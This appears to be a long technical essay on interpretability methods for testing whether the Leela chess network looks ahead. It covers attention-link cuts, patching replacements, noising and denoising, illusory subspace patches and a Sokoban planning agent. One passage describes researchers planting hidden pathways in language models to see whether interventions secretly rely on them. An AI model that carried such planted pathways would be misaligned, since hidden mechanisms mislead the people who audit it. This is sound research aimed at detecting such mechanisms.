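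To give this link a large weight, the head has to pick out h4 from the 64 squares. Leaving aside the adjustment from smolgen, the module that summarises the whole board, the weight depends on a score:

score(g6, h4) = (*W*_Q **h**_g6) · (*W*_K **h**_h4)

The vectors **h** are the residual streams of the two squares after layer 11, and training fixes the matrices *W*_Q and *W*_K. This part of the score is enough to identify the 3rd move's target without smolgen. The two squares must therefore already hold something that marks them as a pair before L12H12 runs, so the network finds h4 in earlier layers.

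The formula has the same form as the probe that recovered the 3rd move's target with 92% accuracy, because Jenner and colleagues modelled the probe on this head. The probe and the head therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### One entry against the other 4,095

The narrower test sets this single entry to zero. The log-odds of the right move then fall by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. The control, which zeroes the head's other 4,095 entries together, has a much smaller effect. The weights for each of the 64 receiving squares add up to 1, so a single entry is at most 1 out of a total of 64, and the control removes at least 63 times as much attention.

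Cutting a link also requires no corrupted position. This helps address the square-by-square patches' bias toward the 3rd move's target, which arises because most corruptions work by spoiling the later moves. The corruptions influenced which head the researchers examined, but they do not affect the result of the cut.

The comparison does favour the chosen entry in another way, because its link ends at g6, the 1st move's target. Information that L12H12 moves to g6 can affect the knight move's score directly, whereas another head must carry on any information it moves to a distant square, and only two layers remain. If nearly all of g6's attention goes to h4, the control removes almost nothing else that reaches g6. A stricter control would cut another large entry that also ends at the 1st move's target, in puzzles that have one.

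In the running example, a knight on g6 attacks h4, so a head that connected the knight's new square to the squares it could reach next would also link g6 to h4, without representing any rook move. Cutting the link between g6 and e5, which the knight would also attack, would help test for such a head. It is an unlikely explanation for the whole dataset, because in most of the puzzles the opponent captures the first piece and a different one makes the 3rd move. Still, cutting a link can identify only the path that information takes, not what the information is.

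### When the first two moves land on different squares

The result reverses in the 17% of puzzles (roughly 3,800) where the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares. In these puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 entries impairs the network more than zeroing the link from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. None of the other experiments shows such a reversal.

The control also does more damage in these puzzles than on the full dataset, although every other cut does less. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function here, and apparently a less important one, since patching the whole head also has a much smaller effect. They also checked whether the head sends its information to the opponent's target square instead, but cutting the link from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target had an even smaller effect than cutting the link to the 1st move's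 target.

The main result for L12H12 is therefore mostly about lines in which the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Cruz examined it and the four heads with the next-largest patching effects, and found that they matter in different kinds of line:

| Head | Where it matters most | Effect of cutting its link from the 3rd to the 1st target |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | 112 puzzles, especially those that end in mate | Strong |
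| L12H17 | Some five-move lines, such as 11231, and more often without mate | Strong |
| L13H3 | Other five-move lines, such as 11223 and 11233 | Weaker |
| L11H10 and L11H13 | 111 puzzles and some longer lines, such as 11112 | Very small |

In 11231 puzzles, where the player's last move returns to the first target square, the network relies more on L12H17 than on L12H12. An experimenter who tested only L12H12 on these puzzles could wrongly conclude that little information travels back from the 3rd move. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. The network may spread the information across many heads in these puzzles or use less of it.

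In the 111 puzzles in the last row of the table, the 1st and 3rd moves land on the same square, so there is no path between two squares to cut. L11H10 and L11H13 could be important in those puzzles for a reason this test cannot detect.

L12H12 can also carry information from moves further ahead. In 11223 puzzles, cutting its links shows that it moves information from the 5th move's target to the targets of both the 1st and 3rd moves. Cruz proposes that what the head carries, like the effects of patching squares, depends on how consecutive moves share squares rather than on how far ahead they are. This rule has exceptions for the head too. In 12334 puzzles, the rule predicts that the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move, but the head carries information from the 3rd move instead.

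### Piece-movement heads

L12H12 would be of little use unless the network could first identify the rook's move to h4 as good. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for heads that carry information in the other direction, from a future move to its consequences. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and found heads whose large entries correspond to the moves of one type of piece. For example, a rook head mostly connects squares on the same rank or file. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

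They hypothesized that the network uses these heads to determine what a piece would do once it reached its new square. For the rook's move to h4, the test works as follows.

1. Select the heads that match the piece making the 3rd move, here the 29 rook heads.
2. In each of them, zero the entries by which squares read from h4.
3. Spare one entry, by which the rook's starting square, d4, reads from h4.
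4. Let the network finish and measure the log-odds of the 1st move.

The exception in step 3 is meant to preserve the 3rd move. The network should still be able to represent the rook's move from d4 to h4 as possible, and d4 may need information about what is on h4 for that. Information can also still flow from d4 to h4, because the cut blocks only what leaves h4. The cut should remove the effect of a rook on h4, above all the check to the king on h8. If the researchers had also cut the link to d4, a fall in the log-odds might have meant only that the network no longer represented the rook move as possible.

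They ran the test on puzzles with more than three moves, so that something remained to be worked out after the third. The running example illustrates the method but is too short to qualify. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. As controls, they cut links in the heads for other types of piece and, separately, the links from a random square. Both had little effect.

The piece-type control is more informative than the random-square control, because most squares have little to do with the combination. For a rook move, the piece-type control covers 49 knight and bishop heads, compared with 29 rook heads, so it can remove more links and still do less harm. Losing information from the 3rd move's target is therefore harmful when the lost links follow the moves of the piece that will land there, but not in general.

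The 60% is hard to compare with the 10% for L12H12 because this cut is much larger. For a rook move, it removes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, at every depth of the network. It may also block information other than consequences. When the 1st and 3rd moves' targets share a rank or file, a rook head could be carrying information directly from the 3rd target to the 1st, and the cut removes that link too. Leaving that link intact would give a cleaner test of whether the network computes consequences.

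The same links could carry information about the current board. Jenner and colleagues accept that piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions, and a rook head might carry the information that h4 has a nearly open line to the king. Neither control rules this out. A better control would cut the links from a tactically matched square outside the principal variation, like the one proposed above for patching.

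### Displacing the right move in forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the single-entry test on forgotten puzzles and again found reductions above 1.5 in more than 10% of them. In 61.6% of puzzles, zeroing the one entry in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 entries. In the puzzle that opens their paper, zeroing the one entry lowered the solution's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

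A fall in log-odds doesn't show that the network would have ranked another move first, so the researchers measured how often the cut moves the solution out of first place. In a forgotten puzzle the solution is never first in the final output, so they read the network's move ranking after the next-to-last layer. They used the 2,068 puzzles in which the solution ranked first at that point and patching the 3rd move's target had an unusually large effect.

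| Entries set to zero | Solution loses first place | Log-odds fall by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd to 1st target in L12H12 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Most-attended other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 3rd to 1st target in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Most-attended other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The controls displace the solution fairly often because its lead is usually narrow. Its median probability at this layer is only 39%, so a small disturbance can change the ranking. The last column is less sensitive to such near-ties. In that column, cutting the link in L12H12 has a large effect about ten times as often as cutting the most-attended other entry.

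Including only puzzles where patching had already shown an effect could inflate these rates, since it selects puzzles in which the 3rd move's target matters. Without this condition, the sample grows to 3,781 puzzles, and cutting both links displaces the solution in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% for the control. The rate is lower, as expected, but still nearly four times the control rate.

#### Does L13H3 act as a backup?

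Cutting L13H3's link as well raises the displacement rate from 29.9% to 44.4%. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. The increase could mean that L13H3 contributes more when L12H12's information is missing, or that both heads always contribute.

Suppose the solution leads its nearest rival by 1.0 in score and each link contributes 0.6 to that lead. Cutting either link leaves the solution ahead by 0.4, and cutting both puts it behind by 0.2, even though neither link compensates for the loss of the other. To detect compensation, a researcher would measure L13H3's contribution with L12H12's link intact and again with it cut, and see whether the contribution grows. L13H3 could compensate because it is one layer later and receives L12H12's output, but L12H17 could not because it runs in parallel with L12H12 in the same layer.

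In either case, a single cut understates how much the network depends on the information. If g6 can obtain it from h4 through another head, the solution may stay in first place even though the network could not have found it without look-ahead. There are many possible routes:

- Each of the 360 heads has its own direct link from h4 to g6.
- Information can go through a third square, using one head for each step. With 62 other squares and 60,480 ordered pairs of heads in different layers, this gives about 3.7 million two-step routes.
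- The contents of h4 also enter smolgen's summary of the board, which adjusts the attention weights between all the other squares.

Most of these routes surely carry nothing relevant, but we can see the problem without finding the ones that do. Sandmann and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds on how often the solution's lead at the next-to-last layer depends on look-ahead.

The bounds are looser than they appear from the raw figures. Zeroing an entry removes information but can also disturb the network, a side effect that other replacements for the original activation are meant to avoid. Subtracting the rate for the most-attended other entry leaves about 24 percentage points for L12H12 and 37 for the two heads together. The bounds also hold only if the link carries information about a future move rather than the present board.

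### Choosing a head by its effect

Jenner and colleagues chose L12H12 because it had the largest average effect, then tested its link on the same puzzles. This is risky because, with 360 heads to choose from, one might have the largest effect by luck.

The risk that a head ranks first by luck depends on the number of puzzles. Suppose none of the 360 heads has a real effect on average, but each head's measured effect varies between puzzles with a standard deviation of 1. Each head's average over 22,500 puzzles would then have a standard error of 1/√22,500, or about 0.007. The largest of the 360 averages would typically be about three standard errors above zero, or 0.02, which is too small to explain L12H12's large lead.

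The same calculation is less reassuring for small groups. With 50 puzzles, the standard error is 0.14, so among 360 heads with no real effect, the largest apparent effect would be about 0.42. Some of Cruz's groups were only slightly larger than 50 puzzles. Cruz also chose additional heads by their patching effects, then cut those heads' links in the groups that had responded most. Cruz proposed the rules about which head handles which pattern after seeing the results, and two of the groups listed as responding strongly to L12H17, 11222 and 12223, don't fit the rule for that head. Cruz's main defence is that groups with similar patterns behave alike, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

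Jenner's team had less freedom in choosing the link. They defined it by the roles of its two squares in the line, so it connects different squares in different puzzles. Three moves have at most six source and target squares, so the team had at most 30 ordered pairs to choose from, rather than 4,096 entries to search for one that happened to work.

The forgotten puzzles provide a fresh test because Leela does not solve them and they played no part in choosing the heads. Sandmann and colleagues used them to test all five heads from the earlier work. Cutting the link from the 3rd to the 1st target again had an outsized effect in L12H12, L12H17 and L13H3, and no visible effect in L11H10 and L11H13. This matches what Cruz found when cutting the same links, so the effects in the first three heads are unlikely to be due to luck.

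Sacrifices are over-represented in both the original and the new puzzles, so averaging over either set favours whichever head handles such lines. A larger or fresh sample with the same bias does not fix this. A better design would divide the puzzles by pattern, choose a head using half of each group, and cut its link on the other half. For puzzles with the 123 pattern, this could show whether a different head does what L12H12 does after a sacrifice, or whether no single head contributes enough for cutting its link to have much effect.

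## What replaces the original activation, and in which direction

A researcher who overwrites the activation at h4 can replace it with something other than an activation from a corrupted board, and can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean position into the corrupted one. Either choice can affect whether a square seems to matter.

### Four replacements

| Replacement at h4 | Question it answers | What later layers receive that they never meet in normal play |
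|---|---|---|
| Activations from a matched corrupted board | Does h4 hold anything that this one change altered? | One square from a slightly different board |
| Activations from a random other position | Does h4 hold anything specific to this position? | One square that disagrees with the other 63 about almost everything |
| The average over many positions | Does it matter how h4 differs from its typical state? | A blend that may match no actual board |
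| Zeros | Does the network need any signal from h4? | A blank that no board produces |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the matched run because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. They compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that track which leader is named, but not those that represent that the answer will be a country, because both prompts call for one. A matched chess board likewise keeps the side to move and nearly all the pieces the same. A random position changes everything at once, which explains why many parts of Leela seemed important when Jenner and colleagues patched from random puzzles.

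Replacing an activation with its average removes what is specific to the position but can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. For example, if one of the numbers at h4 is +1 when a rook can safely reach the square and −1 when it can't, its average over an equal mix of boards is 0, a value the network never computes. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider the average slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning inside a network. Zeroing L12H12's entry also makes the attention weights at g6 add up to less than 1, which never happens in normal attention.

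Random noise is another option. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with matched replacements. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. A few attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on clean sentences they give the right name an average weight of 0.58. Swapping one name for the other in the input preserves this pattern with the roles reversed. When noise is added to the input, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The noise therefore disrupts the copying mechanism as well as removing the information about which name to copy.

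The choice of replacement affects the results of patching. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring the clean activations of the earlier heads that guide the copying fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. In a test of factual recall on a larger model, the peak effect was two to five times as large with noise as with matched prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend using matched prompts wherever possible. Adding a pawn on h6 is the chess equivalent.

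### Six treatments of one chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) tried several replacements for the same activations in a language model with 14 billion parameters, rather than in Leela. The model reads the position as text. Before writing its analysis and move, it computes four "latent thoughts", which are vectors it feeds back to itself in place of words. Kshirsagar left them untouched or altered all four, and counted how often the model then chose a legal move. The table gives the percentages before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves.

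| Treatment of the four thoughts | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average vector, taken from 30 other boards | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Removed, with padding in their place | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

A researcher who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model can't play without its thoughts, and one who had tried only the average vector would have concluded that the thoughts do nothing. Kshirsagar therefore considers a single corruption weak evidence, since the replacement's own side effects may cause the result.

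In the larger sample, only 19% of the outputs with zeros had the required format and a readable move. Of those moves, 59% were legal, about the same as with untouched thoughts. The main side effect of the zeros was therefore to stop the model from answering in the right form, with little sign that they removed knowledge about the board. Padding has a similar problem because the model learned to ignore the padding token, and forcing it to attend to that token did more harm than removing the thoughts.

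Replacing the thoughts with the average vector is a weak test because the thoughts barely differ between boards. Their cosine similarity is about 0.99, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Copying the thoughts from another board would have the same problem, so a null result would have been weak evidence. Replacing the thoughts with random vectors is a stronger test because it changes them much more, and it still does no measurable harm.

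Researchers can also read the same pattern in opposite ways. Kshirsagar compares the results with those of Switch, a model that uses latent thoughts for mathematics. On problems Switch had solved, accuracy fell to 33.3% with zeros in place of the thoughts, by 19 points when the thoughts were skipped, and by 9.5 points with random vectors. The order of severity is the same, but Switch's developers concluded that the thoughts help the model solve problems.

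Kshirsagar's experiment is informative about method but provides little evidence about look-ahead. The model matches a strong engine's top move only 9–10% of the time, roughly the rate Kshirsagar estimates for random legal moves, so there is little playing strength that look-ahead could explain.

### Needed or enough

Patching activations from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean activations at a site are necessary for finding the right move. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted run, where the network does not choose the sacrifice, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and stress that they can give very different results.

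Suppose two sites, P and Q, each carry a signal favouring the sacrifice, and the corruption switches both signals off. The network might sacrifice if either signal is present, or only if both are.

| Patch | Either signal is enough | Both signals are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt P in the clean run | Still sacrifices | Stops |
| Corrupt Q in the clean run | Still sacrifices | Stops |
| Corrupt both in the clean run | Stops | Stops |
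| Restore P in the corrupted run | Sacrifices again | No change |
| Restore Q in the corrupted run | Sacrifices again | No change |

When either signal is enough to produce the effect, damaging one site changes nothing, because the other still produces it, but restoring one site brings back the whole effect. When both signals are needed, damaging one site removes the effect, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A researcher who patches one site at a time in only one direction will therefore miss one of the two arrangements completely.

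Backup heads are a partial case of the first arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups compensated for about 70% of what a damaged component had contributed. A component that normally adds 1.0 to a score would then appear to add only 0.3.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, in which each input adds its own share to a sum. They show that corrupting a clean run identifies all the inputs when both are needed or when they add up, but not when either is enough. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two directions to tell the three arrangements apart. If an input matters only when corrupted, the network needs it together with another input. If it matters only when restored, another input can substitute for it. If it matters both ways, it adds its own share.

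### Two winning follow-ups

Chess positions can have the same structure. If we remove the white pawn on h3 from the running example and add a second white rook that can reach h1, White can mate on h4 or h1 after the knight sacrifice and the capture on g6. A black pawn on h6 blocks both mates, so it still makes a usable corrupted board. A white pawn on g4 stops only the mate on h4, so the sacrifice still wins and the search for corruptions would normally discard that board.

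Copying the corrupted activations at h4 into the clean run may not stop the sacrifice, even if the network looks ahead to both mates, because h1 still holds a winning move. On its own, this result would look like evidence against look-ahead. Two more patches would correct the mistake. Restoring h4 alone on the board with the h6 pawn should bring the sacrifice back, and corrupting h4 and h1 together in the clean run should stop it. If corrupting h4 alone stops the sacrifice, the network probably depends on that line and doesn't use the other as a substitute.

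The existing puzzles contain few positions with several good continuations, because the filters favour a single clear line. This makes the usual direction safer for those puzzles, but the results provide little evidence about positions with several good continuations.

The reverse direction could help even in the original puzzle, when a corruption breaks two preconditions of the mate, as the black pawn on f7 does. If h4 stores only the fact that the h-file will open, restoring it leaves the king's escape to g8 in place, and the network should still reject the sacrifice. If h4 stores the coming mate, the network should choose the sacrifice again, even though it would lose a knight for nothing. That would be strong evidence that h4 holds more than one precondition. If the network still rejected the sacrifice, the result would be less informative, because other squares still hold activations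 from the corrupted board, and these might prevent the move.

A successful restoration also doesn't show where the network worked out the answer. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a clean activation already contains the results of all the clean computation before it. Restoring g6 just before the policy head could revive the sacrifice simply because the answer has reached g6 from elsewhere by then. Success at h4 in layer 10 would show that the square holds enough information at that stage, but not that the network computed it there.

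Zhang and Nanda tested only patches from the clean run into the corrupted run and left the other direction to future work, so their warning about noise only partly applies to the chess patches. In their experiments, the noise affects the whole run except the restored component, while a patch on h4 leaves the other 63 squares with their clean activations at that layer.

### States the network never reaches

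Even a matched patch can combine individually normal activation vectors into a state that the network never reaches by itself. For example, copying from the board with the extra pawn may leave the activations at h4 indicating that the h-file is blocked, while those at h6 still indicate an empty square.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such mismatches are almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's normal states are points in a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the origin and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. The same reasoning applies to a chess patch, because it replaces 768 of the 49,152 numbers that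 describe the board at one layer.

Leaving the normal range may be harmless, if later layers ignore the difference. It causes trouble when it wakes up a part of the network that is otherwise silent. In one of their examples, a unit computes

*u* = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit *u* outputs 0 for all four. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and *u* now outputs 0.5. In this small network, that alone changes the answer to A, so the intervention gives the expected result through a unit that no normal input activates.

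This problem undermines the claim that the network normally reaches its answer this way, but not the claim that changing these activations can change the answer. Among the chess experiments, steering is more exposed to it than patching, because steering adds a direction to the activations instead of copying values from a real run.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. The distance between patched and normal activations did not reliably identify those interventions. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, because patched activations tended to be closer to normal when an intervention succeeded through a planted pathway than when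 it succeeded genuinely.

A check further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later unit to the range it covers in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. In models without planted pathways, no successful patch of a complete activation vector depended on units outside their normal range. This is reassuring for chess, where researchers also copy complete vectors. But when a planted pathway kept every unit within its range and only the combination of their values was abnormal, the check detected at most 2.6% of cases. A patch on h4 could create such a combination.

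Comparing the 3rd move's target with other squares also helps rule out general disturbance as the explanation. Patching any square whose activations changed creates a mismatch with its neighbours, so the mismatch alone wouldn't explain why patching the target has a larger effect than patching other squares, unless the corruption changed the target's activations more.

### Patching a direction inside a site

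A more specific objection applies when researchers replace only part of a vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a single direction can activate a dormant path. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)
output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output ignores *h*₁, and *h*₂ is 0 for every input, so the input affects the output only through *h*₃. A base input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching only the direction in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ increase equally sets their sum to the source value, 5, and keeps their difference at the base value, 1. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

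The patch gives exactly the right output, 5, because the change in the disconnected unit *h*₁ pushes *h*₂ to a value it never takes in normal operation. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the network keeps its input in that direction. Copying all three units would also give 5, but *h*₂ would stay at 0 and the signal would take its normal path.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference vanished. Replacing all the hidden units of one feed-forward layer gave −8%, a slight change in the wrong direction, while replacing one learned direction inside the same layer gave 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that has no direct effect on later layers, the figure fell to 13.5%, as expected if that part had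 been activating a dormant one. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives this reply some support because, as Makelov and colleagues note, rotating the coordinates used to describe the hidden layer makes the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal.

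Later measurements support both sides. Liu and Chen trained directions on models with planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81–100% of the successes in the "he" or "she" task came through them. An optimiser will therefore use a hidden pathway if an easy one exists, but it is less clear how often one exists in an ordinary network. They also searched unmodified models, excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. None of the 2,232 successes in one model depended on out-of-range units, but about 30% of the successes on a grammar task in another model did.

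This objection barely applies to whole-square patches, because they copy everything at h4 and the rules of chess, not an optimiser, determine which square to patch. It does apply to searching for a direction *within* h4 that represents the rook's future move, and to the proposal to swap one precondition of the mate without another inside the same site. For those experiments, a researcher should also patch the whole square. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole square has almost none, a dormant path is a likely explanation.

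### Maps flexible enough to match anything

Makelov and colleagues' examples use straight directions. A researcher could instead pass the activations through a flexible, reversible function, swap some of the resulting numbers and convert them back. This would be useful if the network stored a future move in some curved or tangled form. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the function, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

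- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer preserves enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions show why the result is possible. If the activations identify the exact input, the function can act as a lookup table. For each swap, it finds the output the algorithm would give and supplies activations that produce it. The match then comes from the function's power and is not evidence of how the network works.

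Using flexible functions, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for the name-completion task to language models with random weights. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though these models had learned nothing. With linear functions, accuracy came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The flexible functions failed to match one algorithm for a simpler task, where accuracy stayed near 50%. Further tests suggested that the function was still too small. Sutter and colleagues also describe the construction in their proof as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that such a function could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs.

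One reply is to restrict which functions count as evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the problem to which operations on a network may support a claim about its algorithm. It also reports that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store variables this way. Linear functions are therefore a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that they are enough for a chess network.

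Whole-square patches avoid this problem because they don't use a fitted function. If someone later fits a flexible function to isolate the rook's move inside h4, the natural control is to fit the same function to a copy of Leela with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with their probe. If the swaps also succeed in the random copy, their success in the trained network isn't evidence that Leela looks ahead.

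## Interventions that should change the plan rather than spoil the move

In nearly all the chess experiments so far, a researcher overwrites some activations and measures how much probability the right move loses. Many faults can cause that loss, from the removal of a single precondition of the checkmate to a state the network never normally reaches. Far fewer faults would make the network choose a specific alternative the experimenter had named in advance.

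The named move has to gain more than its share, however. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other moves together gain whatever the right move loses. Suppose the sacrifice has a probability of 50% and the named rival has 5%. If a patch lowers only the sacrifice's score, until its probability is 10%, the other moves share 90% instead of 50%. The rival rises to 9%, although the patch did nothing for it. To detect real redirection, a researcher can compare the rival *m* with some unrelated move *n*:

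log(*pₘ*/*pₙ*) = *zₘ* − *zₙ*

The sacrifice's score doesn't appear in this formula, so a patch that only lowers that score leaves the ratio unchanged, while a patch that redirects the network towards *m* raises it. The experimenter should also avoid using the network's second choice as *m*, because the network will play that move by default once the first choice's score has fallen far enough.

### Two good lines in one position

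The standard puzzles have one good line, so the look-ahead hypothesis doesn't say what the network should play instead. Cruz looked for puzzles with two good lines, A and B. Below, 1A and 3A are the target squares of the player's two moves in line A, and 1B and 3B are those in line B. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

- The principal variation has three moves and doesn't end in mate, since Leela seems to process mates differently.
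- Leela gives each of the two first moves at least 30%, and one of them begins the principal variation.
- After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and then gives one follow-up at least 70%.
- The squares 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B are all different, and the replies land on different squares from the follow-ups.
- The weak model finds the puzzle hard but the reply obvious, as in the earlier datasets.
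- Some small change to the board gives a usable corruption for both lines.

Of 4,062,423 puzzles, 609 remained, or about one in 6,700.

The last condition keeps the comparison between the lines fair. If the corruption spoiled only line A, patching 3B might have no effect even when the network relied on line B.

Patching 1B consistently raises the log-odds of line A's first move, and patching 1A does the same for line B. This is unsurprising, because the policy head reads each first move from its own target square. But patching 3B also often raises the log-odds of line A's first move, and patching 3A often does the same for line B, although neither first move lands on a follow-up square. General damage would be unlikely to shift the odds toward whichever line was left unpatched.

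Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves. The result does suggest that each follow-up square supports the first move of its own line, but the rise in the other line's log-odds adds little to that. Suppose the two first moves have 45% each and all other moves share 10%. If a patch on 3B lowers the score of line B's first move by 1, that move's log-odds fall by 1. The log-odds of line A's first move rise by

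log((0.45 + 0.10) / (0.45*e*⁻¹ + 0.10)) ≈ 0.73

even though its score hasn't changed. The network may therefore score each line separately and compare them only when it converts scores into probabilities. The behaviour of L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st, fits this account. When both lines have the pattern it responds to, it appears to move information within each line and not between them. To look for an earlier comparison, a researcher could check whether patching 3B changes the score of line A's first move relative to an unrelated move.

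Cruz also writes that corrupting the squares of one line often leads the network to pick the other. When the two moves are nearly tied, the direction of the shift is more informative than the switch itself. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, though, the two first moves differ noticeably in probability, which Cruz suggests may explain why some effects are small.

The results come from 267 of the 609 puzzles, sorted by which moves share squares into groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71. Two of these groups fall below the minimum of 50 that Cruz used elsewhere. If the effect of a patch varied between puzzles with a standard deviation of 1, an average shift would have to exceed about 0.3 in the smallest group and 0.2 in the largest to stand out from noise. The groups are big enough to detect a fairly large shift in a consistent direction, but too small to show whether 3B matters more in one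 group than in another, or whether "often" reflects a real difference between kinds of position.

### Blocking one mate, then both

In the 2024 interview, Filan proposed a similar test. Suppose a player can mate by starting with either the knight or the rook, and the network chooses the knight. If an intervention removed the knight's later mate and the network then chose the rook, its choice would depend on its future moves in a structured way.

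Jenner replied that he and his colleagues had briefly tried something similar in a few puzzles they set up themselves, each with two first moves that led to mate. They measured the network's estimate of who was winning, not its choice of move. The estimate stayed high when they intervened on only one of the two moves, but fell by more than the separate effects would suggest when they intervened on both. Jenner told Filan that this looked like "some kind of logical 'or' or maximum structure". They never published the result, because they had no easy way to automatically find enough such puzzles to test it rigorously.

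A network that evaluated both lines and kept the better one would behave this way. So would a network that added up evidence of a win, because a winning estimate can't exceed 100%. Suppose each available mate adds 4 to the log-odds of winning, which would otherwise be −2. With both mates the log-odds are 6, an estimate of 99.8%. Blocking one gives 2, or 88%, and blocking both gives −2, or 12%, so the estimate stays high until both are blocked, even though the network never takes a maximum. The log-odds distinguish the two networks, because addition predicts two equal drops of 4, while a maximum predicts almost no drop after the first block and a large one after the second.

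### Pushing a Sokoban agent onto another route

Researchers have produced clearer redirections in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play by trial and error, with no built-in model of how its actions change the board. The agent is a recurrent network, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board and updates them three times before each action.

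The researchers hypothesised that the agent stores its plan as two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't.

The linear probe trained for each fact reads only the 32 numbers at one square and chooses among up, down, left, right and never. Each probe learns one vector **w**ₖ of 32 numbers for each answer *k*, or 160 numbers in all. The probes predict these facts far better from the agent's internal state than similar probes do from the visible board.

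The same vectors can write to the internal state as well as read it. Adding **w**ₖ to the activations **g** at a square makes the probe's answer there more likely to be *k*:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**ₖ

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally follows, and a longer one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. There were 25 levels of each type, which rotations and reflections expanded to 200. The intervention had two parts:

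1. At every step, add the vector for "never" to squares on the short route.
2. Add the vector for the direction that begins the long route to one square, until the agent steps onto that square or pushes the box off it.

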